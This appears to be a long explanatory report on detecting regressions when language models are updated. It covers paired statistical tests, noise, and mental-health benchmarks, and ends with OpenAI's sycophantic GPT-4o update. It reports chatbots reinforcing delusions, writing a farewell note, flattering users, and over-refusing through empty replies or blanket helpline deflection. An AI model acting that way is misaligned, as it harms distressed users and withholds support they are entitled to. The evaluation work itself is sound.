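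Some of their signals use only one version of the model. The simplest is confidence, the probability the model assigns to its chosen option or, for longer answers, to a typical token. On multiple-choice questions, they also tried the gap between the two best options and how widely the model spreads its attention over the prompt. Other signals compare versions by measuring the KL divergence between their outputs, the difference in the probability they assign to the same reply, or how much their internal activations differ.

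A signal can look useful only because it duplicates information already in the new version's confidence. To check for this, Sheng and Lu fitted a simple statistical model that predicts flips from confidence, added one other signal, and tested whether the predictions improved on held-out items. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen non-flip (0.5 is guessing).

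No signal worked for every benchmark and update. Confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on MATH. Adding the difference in reply probability raised the MATH score by 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and barely changed it for the other two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the same signal raised the score by 0.215 for one update and lowered it by 0.112 for another, but these figures are unreliable because each update had only 10 to 17 flips. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

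Those scores also depend on knowing which items the old version got right, which a developer can't know for live requests. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. In three cases, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version. Only one case showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. They had picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do worse.

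Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets overall. Sheng and Lu's results suggest that it does not predict well which answers the model will lose, so a developer still has to run both versions of the model on the test items and compare their answers.

### Some flips happen without any update

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on 25,282 test items with the same command, and the model always took the most probable next token. About 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong, while the total score moved by 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or software that ran the model raised the share to as much as 2.8%.

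A model can respond differently to the same prompt because of rounding. In a computer's limited-precision arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. A tiny difference can change one token, which may then change everything after it. Live chat products usually also choose tokens partly at random, which adds variation.

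A stable total can hide this variation. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in the next, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. The model had not changed, so negative flips are evidence of damage only if there are more of them after an update than in a rerun of the old version.

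Noise is especially misleading when a developer builds a test from items the old version got right. The old version scores 100% on such a test by construction, so random variation can only make the new version look worse. If the old version solves each of a set of problems 80% of the time, an identical copy will fail about a fifth of those the old version solved in one run. Developers who collect successful old replies as a regression test should therefore run the old version on the same prompts again and use that second score as the baseline.

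Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from noise by asking each model every question ten times and applying a test from clinical psychology. Clinicians use the test to check whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. Here, it divides the change in a question's success rate by the typical error of such a difference, and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96.

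Qwen3-8B scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and Cacioli found that it was reliably better on 15.3% of them and reliably worse on 12.7%. On half of the questions that reliably changed, the number of correct answers out of ten shifted by at least nine, so most of the changes can't be noise. The losses were also concentrated in particular subjects. Qwen3-8B did worse in law but better in the other three subjects, and Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics.

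Cacioli also compared the Llama results with an ordinary test that asks each question once. That test missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the flips it showed were not reliable. The 42% may be too high, because Cacioli's method uses one error figure for all questions. That figure is small because many questions are always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. For Llama, the method counts a change of two answers in ten as reliable, but a question with an unchanged success rate of 50% would show a change at least that large about half the time by chance.

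### A paired test

To see whether the drop from 70% to 68% is more than noise, the developer can sort the 1,000 problems by what each version did:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 655 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 275 |

The 930 problems on which the versions had the same result contribute nothing to the difference. If the update had done no overall damage, each of the 70 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks how surprising the actual split would then be. With b negative flips and c positive ones,

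z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (45 − 25) / √70 ≈ 2.4.

Fair coins would produce a split at least this uneven, in this direction, about 1% of the time. The loss is therefore probably real.

Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of problems gives a very different answer:

z = (0.70 − 0.68) / √(0.70 × 0.30/1000 + 0.68 × 0.32/1000) ≈ 1.0.

By this calculation the drop looks like ordinary noise. But the calculation allows for one version having got easier problems, and here both versions got the same ones. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, in comparisons between a compressed model and the original, this mistake typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With the paired test, they detected a drop of 0.79 points in a Llama model that stored some of its intermediate results less precisely.

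The test has several versions, and the choice between them matters when there are few flips. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the simple formula above detects real differences more often.

Published reports often give only the total scores before and after an update, as OpenAI did when its October 2025 update lowered SimpleQA accuracy from 0.46 to 0.44. Treating the two scores as independent, with about 4,000 questions each, gives z ≈ 1.8, just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Because OpenAI rounded the scores, the true drop could be anything from one point to three, and z anything from 0.9 to 2.7. Question-by-question results from before and after the update would show whether the drop is statistically significant. A two-point drop would give z ≈ 4.0 if 10% of the answers had changed from right to wrong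 or the reverse, and about 2.3 if 30% had. These results would also show whether the lost answers had anything in common, such as a medical subject.

### More runs or more questions

A score is uncertain for two reasons, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Data noise arises because another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. If the developer asks N questions K times each, the uncertainty in the difference between two versions is

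√[(V_data + V_prediction / K) / N],

where each V is the variance from one source. Suppose that, with one run, prediction noise contributes two points of uncertainty and data noise one. The total is √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 points. Ten runs reduce it to √(0.4 + 1), or about 1.2. Further runs can't bring it below one point, because only more questions reduce the data noise.

Across many pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, was usually larger than data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs therefore helps a lot. On HumanEval, an unpaired comparison of typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

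Testing one updated model repeatedly doesn't show how much the result depends on chance during training. This matters when a researcher claims that one training method does less damage than another, because training again with a different random seed might reverse the order. A developer deciding whether to release a particular set of weights can ignore this variation, because users will get those same weights.

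### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If the developer had used 200 problems instead of 1,000 and the flips had occurred at the same rates, with 9 negative and 5 positive, the loss would still be two points, but z would be only 4/√14, or about 1.1. A developer who releases every update without a significant loss would release this one, and would miss real losses more often with smaller tests. If the true loss is two points and 7% of items flip, a 200-item test has only about a 28% chance of detecting it at the one-sided 5% level.

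A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the update. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a set margin, and the update passes only if the data are inconsistent with that assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the same rule in terms of a confidence bound. For a one-sided 5% level, the developer calculates

largest plausible loss = observed loss + 1.645 × √(p/N),

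where p is the share of items that flip in either direction and N is the number of items. The update passes if this figure is below the margin. This is the statistical form of the constraint that no protected ability may fall by more than ε_k.

In the example with 1,000 problems, the largest plausible loss is 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 points, so the update fails at a one-point margin. An update with 35 flips in each direction would have an observed loss of zero, but it would also fail because the true loss could plausibly be as large as 1.4 points. The developer would need to test more problems before concluding anything.

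To give a harmless update an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / margin²

items, where 0.842 is the value that corresponds to 80%. With 7% of items flipping and a one-point margin, this is 6.18 × 0.07 / 0.0001, or about 4,300.

| Items that flip | Half-point margin | One-point margin | Two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7,400 | 1,900 | 460 |
| 7% | 17,300 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
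| 20% | 49,500 | 12,400 | 3,100 |

These numbers assume that the update does no damage. If it lowers the score by half a point and the margin is one point, the 7% case needs about 17,300 items. By the same formula, a 500-problem test such as MATH500 is large enough for a margin of about three points. An update that changes fewer answers needs fewer test items, which is a practical reason to prefer methods that keep the model close to the reference version.

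The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer who finds that the largest plausible loss is 1.4 points can then decide that 1.5 is acceptable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration also requires the margin to be set in advance for drug trials. The paper used a margin of two points, the smallest its comparisons could resolve, and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. Suitable test conversations about suicide are scarce, so the developer may be unable to collect enough of them to show that an update stays within a small margin.

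A test can also fail to establish either that a model has changed or that it has stayed the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays, and none passed its test for unchanged agreement with human graders. For four, the agreement had clearly changed. For the fifth, a Llama model, the plausible change ran from a fall of 0.013 to a rise of 0.030, so the result was inconclusive. Because an update can change how a grader scores, a developer must use the same version of the grader on both versions of the model.

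### Stopping early and checking fewer items

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they seem clear produces too many false alarms with an ordinary significance test, because noise can cross the threshold at each check. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a test that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. It works like a series of bets against a hypothesis, for instance that the update is no worse than the tolerance allows. An imaginary stake starts at 1 and rises or falls with each new result. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A developer who rejects the hypothesis only when the stake reaches 20 therefore has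 at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues run four such tests at once, with a stricter threshold of 40, to decide whether an update has improved the model, worsened it or made a negligible difference.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, saves effort in another way, by having people check only the items on which the two versions give different answers, since neither can be worse where the answers match. If the versions disagree on 0.8% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.8 points, so an update that is allowed to lose one point passes without anyone marking an answer. The developer must first measure the rate of disagreement on enough requests. In Balachandran's experiments, which included small language models trained as classifiers, 56% of harmless updates passed in this way.

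Neither way of reducing the amount of checking is easy to apply to conversation. Two versions of a chat model almost never write the same reply to a grieving user, so every pair of replies needs checking. Balachandran also excludes chat quality scored by a judge from the guarantee. In simulations with a tolerance of five points, Zhou and colleagues' method needed 23 to 159 human labels when the two versions' answers differed on 15% of prompts, but 128 to 1,535 when they differed on every prompt.

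### Testing many abilities at once

A developer protecting 20 abilities needs at least 20 tests. If the update has damaged nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant loss at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the level by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value (the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as extreme) of 0.25% or less. Holm's correction, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The study that retested Opus 5 applied Holm's correction to 40 McNemar tests.

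Non-inferiority tests don't need a stricter significance level when an update must pass all 20, because more tests don't give a harmful update a better chance of passing. But if a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 10,800 items per test instead of 4,300. Most developers won't have that many for every ability, so they will have to protect fewer abilities, accept wider margins or reject many harmless updates.

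Combining the tests into one requires fewer items but can hide a loss in a single ability. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to combine them. The first pools all the flips, which works best when the damage is widespread. The second uses only the test with the most convincing drop, and the third combines the p-values. For a Llama model compressed to 8-bit weights, the pooled result was not significant (p = 0.21), but the largest single drop was (p = 0.014). A safety update that damages only emotional support would probably produce the same pattern.

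Kübler and colleagues report damage if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05, which could allow false alarms up to 15% of the time. They also tested many compressed models. Some of their weaker findings, including a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model, could therefore be false alarms. The drop of 0.79 points could not plausibly be one, because its pooled p-value was about 0.00002.

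### Tests that can no longer show a loss

A large test may contain few items that can show a change. In Cacioli's comparisons, 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen were either always right or always wrong with both versions. Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items whose results never change when the old version answers them repeatedly with some randomness. This nearly halved MMLU-Pro and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Removing these items is riskier when testing a safety update, because a model might answer a question about morphine correctly every time until the update teaches it to refuse, and that question would no longer be in the test.

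A test is saturated when the old version scores nearly 100% on it. The model may have more ability than the test requires, and could lose some of it before any answer changes. Harder problems of the same kind would show the loss sooner.

More items or a better statistical method can't repair a leaked test, one whose questions and answers were in the training data. The model may recall answers it could no longer work out, so its score stays high while its reasoning declines. The score can also fall while reasoning stays intact, if an update weakens the model's memory of the answers. New questions written after both versions finished training avoid both errors.

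A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer makes ten equally good candidates and keeps the one that scores best on 1,000 items. With 7% of items flipping, noise alone will make the winner look about a point better than it is. This could hide a one-point loss, so the final comparison needs items that played no part in the choice.

### Testing whether behaviour stays consistent

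Another kind of test checks whether a model responds consistently when the wording of a request changes but its meaning doesn't. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tests successive versions of text classifiers this way. These classifiers assign a label such as "positive" or "negative" to a piece of text. Alteron changes each example in a way that has a known effect on the right label. Adding a space or a typing error should not change the label, while adding "not" to a film review may reverse it. Alteron uses only examples that both versions classify correctly in their original form, and measures how often each version also classifies the altered form correctly.

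Hossain and colleagues tested three successive updates to a small language model: retraining, compression into a smaller model, and storage at lower precision. They tested each update on nine combinations of dataset and type of alteration, which gave 27 reports. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under its rules. All 16 involved trivial alterations, such as changes to spacing or capitals and typing errors.

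In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on 7,513 examples that both versions got right, adding extra spaces left 69% of the old version's answers correct and only 45% of the new version's. Noise can't explain a drop of that size on so many examples. However, the old version was a poor classifier, and a model that gives nearly every example the same label will seldom change its answer because of an extra space. Some of the lost consistency may therefore have come from the new version's answers depending more on the text.

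Alteron has not been tried on chat models, whose replies are free text rather than labels, but a developer could still borrow the idea. "I cant stop crying since mum died" and "I can't stop crying since Mum died" should get equally supportive replies, and either both replies or neither should include a hotline number. A program can check for the hotline number without an answer key, but somebody still has to judge whether the replies are equally supportive.

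## How are conversational and emotional abilities measured across versions?

To compare two versions statistically, a developer must score every reply, but supportive conversation has no answer key. Researchers instead list what a good reply contains and have clinicians or another model check each reply against the list. Several large tests of this kind have appeared since 2025. They are better at finding dangerous replies than at measuring ordinary support, and small changes in the test or the grader can change scores more than switching versions does.

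### Why these abilities are harder to score than mathematics

Good replies to a troubled person may have little in common. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user wants to stop taking an anxiety drug. The user thinks it may be clonazepam or citalopram, won't see a doctor, and finally asks whether it is safe to stop right now. One good reply might start with a plain no, and another might start by helping the user find the name on the bottle. A grader who saw only the last message couldn't judge either reply properly, because the danger depends on which drug it is, and the user gave the two names earlier.

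Graders also disagree with each other. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, but two people who each called half of the replies desirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Correcting the midpoint of 74% for chance gives (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Disagreement between clinicians can look like a change in the model. If one clinician rated the old version and another rated the new one, about a quarter of the verdicts would differ even if the replies were identical. The same people should therefore rate both versions, without knowing which is which.

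Raters seem to agree more when the form is more detailed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate simulated conversations about suicide. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, and all three agreed on 75% of the ratings. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.77. But the clinicians had trained together on the form and, like the researchers, all worked for Spring Health, so outsiders might agree less.

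### Scoring single replies

The simplest method is to ask professionals what they think of a reply. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench* (a different team from the one behind LifeAlign), took 100 questions that people had posted on a counselling forum, on 20 topics including grief, anxiety and parenting. Three models answered each question, and the researchers added the forum's top-voted answer from a therapist. Five professionals rated each of the 400 answers without knowing who or what had written it, which produced 2,000 ratings on six dimensions. The models' average scores were as follows:

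| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 |
| Fit to the person's situation (1–5) | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| Flagged for medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% |

Ten professionals also wrote 120 questions to expose faults they had seen in these answers. Nine models answered them, and each tended to fail in its own way. A developer could ask both versions of a model the same questions to see whether an update had brought back an old fault.

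CounselBench covers only single questions and answers, so it can't test whether a model uses what someone said earlier in a conversation. Its ratings are also slow to collect. The median professional spent 82 minutes on 20 answers, so 2,000 ratings take well over a hundred hours of skilled work.

A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. Some criteria describe faults and have negative points. The score for a reply is

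points for all the criteria it meets / total positive points available.

Suppose a user writes, "I can't sleep since the funeral. I keep going over what I should have said to him." Reply A talks about the regret and asks what the user wishes they had said. Reply B offers condolences and a helpline number.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the regret about what went unsaid | +4 | Yes | No |
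| Invites the person to say more | +3 | Yes | No |
| Offers some help with sleeping | +3 | No | No |
| Gives a helpline number in place of an answer | −5 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.7 | −5/10 = −0.5 |

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, uses this formula with criteria written by physicians. Developers often report HealthBench scores for new models, but the total score doesn't show how a model handles mental health. Flathers and colleagues therefore picked out the 610 conversations that are mainly about mental health. A model screened the collection, and three clinicians decided which conversations to include. A developer that has kept its detailed HealthBench results can calculate a score on these 610 conversations for old versions without running them again.

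In one test, 20 models each wrote one reply per conversation, and the best five scored too close together to separate. In three families, the newest model scored lower than its predecessor: Kimi K3 was 0.059 below Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 was 0.029 below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.014 below GPT-5.5. The first two drops are well outside the range of chance, but the third is marginal. All three newer models had improved on general benchmarks. Because they were whole new models, the drops can't be attributed to safety training.

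The test also detects over-refusal. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty reply to 10 of the 610 conversations. In one, a person who had lived with anxiety for two years and no longer trusted doctors asked what they could buy at a pharmacy. The empty reply scored −0.34, presumably because some criteria deduct points for leaving things out.

Even so, HealthBench-Psych is only partly a test of emotional support. Some of the users in its conversations are clinicians who want help with a patient's notes. The largest group of conversations (112) is about mental health around pregnancy and birth, while 19 are about suicide or self-harm and at most 18 are about grief, so a model could become colder towards bereaved people without much effect on its total score.

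OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a newer test that more than 80 licensed experts helped build. OpenAI created it because most earlier tests had focused on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria.

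Ordinary conversations like these can show whether an update has made a model too cautious. But the 5,262 criteria average only about four per conversation, so a reply could lose much of its warmth without losing a point if none of its criteria concern warmth. OpenAI also trains models that others will judge by this test, so it would help if outside clinicians checked the criteria.

### Scoring whole conversations

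A single reply can't show whether a model stays supportive throughout a long conversation. Testing this requires someone to play the user, because what a person says next depends on the model's last reply. Researchers now usually use another model for this role.

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of this kind in August 2026. It wrote profiles for 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations of about 20 messages each, roughly four for every pairing of user and model. Model graders then checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

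The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide, and they more often helped users connect with other people. Their remaining failures tended to arise when they treated the user's situation as a task. For example, a model might help with a story about suicide even when the details suggested the story was about the user.

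Using the same simulated users for every model makes comparisons between versions much fairer, since no two real people have the same conversation. But the conversations still diverge after the first reply. If the old version calms the user and the new one irritates them, the rest of the conversation is harder for the new version. This is realistic, but the developer has to read the transcripts to find where a conversation went wrong.

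The alternative is to write the earlier part of the conversation in advance and score only what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes tests that mostly work this way. They are typically very long conversations in which the earlier replies include bad behaviour from past models. Both versions start from the same point. However, the test measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes, so a version that would never have made those mistakes gets no credit for avoiding them.

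Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. Transluce tried to improve realism with data from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the companies scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves.

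### Why safety and support need separate scores

In CounselBench, GPT-4 had the fewest flags for medical advice, but its overall quality score was a full point below Llama's. GPT-4 declined to answer in about a third of its replies and told the person to consult a professional. Llama had twice as many flags, but some were for recommending therapy techniques, which a person might have found useful. Llama also scored higher on empathy, so comparing the models only on medical advice or only on empathy would lead to different choices.

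The same thing can happen between two versions of one model. Suppose a developer has 100 test conversations, 20 with people at risk of suicide and 80 with people who are grieving, lonely or worn out. The safety score is the share of the 20 who get a helpline number and nothing harmful. The support score is the average rubric score for the other 80.

| Version | Safety | Support | Average of the two |
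|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Update that always gives a helpline number | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Update that gives one when there are signs of risk | 95% | 79% | 87% |

The update that always gives a number looks perfect if only safety is measured. It still ranks above the reference version when the safety and support scores are averaged, although it is worse for most of the people in the test. If support is scored separately and may fall at most two points below the reference version, this update fails and the more selective one passes.

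A developer also has to keep the safety score, because a model could score well on empathy by listening kindly to someone planning suicide, yet never mention a helpline. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently don't refer people to help.

VERA-MH, the test that Bentley and colleagues studied, has separate ratings for guiding people to human care and for holding a supportive conversation. Robotic or repetitive replies lose marks, as do resources that are overwhelming or poorly targeted. But the grader rates support only when the user has shown some sign of suicide risk. If a model offers a helpline to someone who is just tired, the grader records a false alarm and marks the other four dimensions "not relevant". The test therefore doesn't measure whether the rest of that reply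 was kind.

Other recent tests also assess both safety and the quality of the conversation. *K-Bench* (2026) began with a panel of ten people, including clinicians, AI developers and people with experience as patients. They decided that a model should not only detect a crisis but also hold a competent conversation while it explores the risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. The test scored six models on the safety and helpfulness of their responses in suicide-related conversations. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases.

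Safety may need more than one score. Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply, as Axios reported. For example, a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note they asked for. A grader that checked only for a helpline number would pass this reply, while one that checked only for harmful content would miss that the newer model had encouraged the person to seek support.

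### Can another model do the grading?

Clinicians are too slow and expensive to rate every candidate version, so most large tests use a model as the grader. Flathers and colleagues gave the grader a conversation and one criterion at a time, and it returned a yes or no with an explanation. These answers are easier to check than a single score out of ten, because a clinician can see which criterion the grader got wrong.

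Evidence on how well model graders match professionals is mixed. Bentley and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 between a model grader and the clinicians' consensus. Individual clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, but this doesn't make the grader better than a clinician, because a consensus of three contains less random error than one person's ratings. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that model graders consistently rated answers too highly and overlooked safety concerns that professionals had noticed. One likely reason for the difference is that VERA-MH divides each judgement into specific items, while most of the CounselBench ratings are broad impressions. The studies also used different graders and conversations.

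Model graders also tend to give higher scores to long replies and to replies that agree with the user. A rubric doesn't remove the bias towards length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet each positive criterion. This bias can distort comparisons after a safety update, which may add several sentences of caution or cut a reply down to a refusal. The bias towards agreement is dangerous when a user holds a delusion, because agreeing with it is harmful. A developer can test for both biases by giving the grader pairs of replies in which the second differs only by adding useless sentences or by agreeing with something the user has got wrong. If the second reply scores higher, the grader needs new instructions or a replacement.

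A grader's bias distorts the comparison only if it affects the versions differently. If the grader gives every reply half a point too much, the error cancels out when the developer subtracts one version's score from the other's. But if the grader gives the extra half point only to replies with a helpline number, an update that adds the number everywhere will seem to improve the replies by up to half a point. Clinicians should check a sample of replies from both versions, including ones where the new style is most obvious.

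The developer also has to freeze the grader, including its instructions and settings. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade the same stored replies, which shows what can happen otherwise:

| Grader | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.600 | 0.534 | −0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.586 | 0.518 | −0.068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.695 | 0.652 | −0.043 |

All three graders scored the newer model lower than the older one. But if a developer had graded the old model with Claude Haiku and the new one with Gemini, the score would have risen from 0.586 to 0.652. The graders ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order and differed mainly in how strict they were. After Flathers and colleagues corrected for strictness, no grader gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own company.

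Keeping the same grader is hard because companies update and retire the models that developers use for grading. The best protection is to save the replies from the old version of the tested model, so that a new grader can score both the old and new replies.

OpenAI's own reports show how far scores can move when the model stays the same. It published scores for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant in October, and OpenAI published them again in November alongside GPT-5.1:

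| Test | August version, first report | August version, second report | October version, first report | October version, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |

The August version's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points in a month. OpenAI had said this test had more than 1,000 conversations, so chance can't explain the rise. The conversations or the grader had probably changed. On self-harm intent, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.909, which is 2.4 points below the October version's score in the first report but 1.6 points above its score in the second. OpenAI was right to score the older versions again, and had warned in October that future measurements might not be comparable.

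### Offline tests and live traffic

An offline evaluation uses stored or simulated conversations before release. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also measured undesired replies on live traffic during A/B tests, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one over the same period. The two kinds of measurement gave different answers:

| Comparison with the previous version | Offline score | Live traffic |
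|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | Fell from 0.944 to 0.883 | Slight improvement, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | Fell from 0.986 to 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | Rose from 0.466 to 0.684 | Slight improvement, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | Fell from 0.812 to 0.785 | Improvement, high confidence |

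These results can all be true because the offline tests consist of hard cases, close to the worst that OpenAI expects, while the live figures mostly reflect milder conversations. GPT-5.1 Thinking may have become slightly worse with a few very attached users in long conversations and better with everyone else. Developers should give more weight to the offline score if they care most about rare disasters, and to the live score if they care more about typical replies.

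Measurements from live use are uncertain because the relevant conversations are rare. Suppose an A/B test gives each version a million messages. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, about 100 of each version's messages would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the old version replies badly to ten of them and the new version to five, the failure rate appears to have halved. But even if both versions were equally likely to fail, 15 failures would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

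OpenAI also has to find those 100 messages among the million. It uses an automatic system and accepts many false alarms so that it doesn't miss too many real cases. Any cases it misses are likely to be the ambiguous ones, which Mpathic found models handle less well. The live figures could therefore improve while replies to people who only hint at their distress stay the same or get worse.

Live traffic shows how people respond to the new version, but their responses can complicate the result. If an update makes the model deflect whenever someone mentions loneliness, some users will stop mentioning it. The number of bad replies about loneliness may then fall because there are fewer of those conversations. A developer can look for this by comparing how often the subject comes up among users of each version.

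The GPT-5.1 figures also leave out most of what users would call conversation. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor, but the system card addendum is about safety and includes no score for how conversational the model is.

### Developer interfaces and consumer apps

Most outside researchers test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send messages to the model, but most people use an app. The app can add its own system prompt, a router, safety classifiers and banners with crisis resources, so an API test might miss a safeguard that users have or a fault that the app introduces.

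OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their models in the apps and through the API. Apart from the banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps. API results are therefore a reasonable guide to what the model writes in the app for the behaviours Transluce tested. They may not be a good guide to its warmth or tone, because a system prompt can easily change these.

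The banners affect how a grader should score referrals. If the app displays a helpline number above the conversation, the model doesn't need to repeat it in every message and can respond to what the person said. In an API test, where no banner appears, the same reply would look like a failure to refer. A developer who trains the model to pass that test may produce an app that gives the number twice and says less about the person's problem.

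Older versions are hard to test as people used them. Companies had removed GPT-4o and other models of its generation from their apps by the time of Transluce's study, so Transluce could test them only through the API. It notes that the models may have behaved differently in the apps, which had their own safeguards. Transluce found that these models reinforced delusions or mania at rates of 69% to 82%, but the rates in the apps may have been higher or lower.

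## How do developers decide whether to release or withdraw an update?

A developer with a finished update has test scores, opinions from people who have talked to the new version, and results from a trial on a small share of users. When these conflict, the developer has to decide which to believe. OpenAI has described two such decisions in detail. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that did well in its tests, then withdrew it within days. In August 2026 it released a version of GPT-5.6 that scored significantly worse than its predecessor on a test about self-harm, after a trial with real users showed no such decline.

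### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This was one of a series of updates to ChatGPT's personality and helpfulness, not a safety-only update. But it shows how a change in a model's manner can get through a developer's checks, and a safety update that makes a model colder or more evasive could get through in the same way.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

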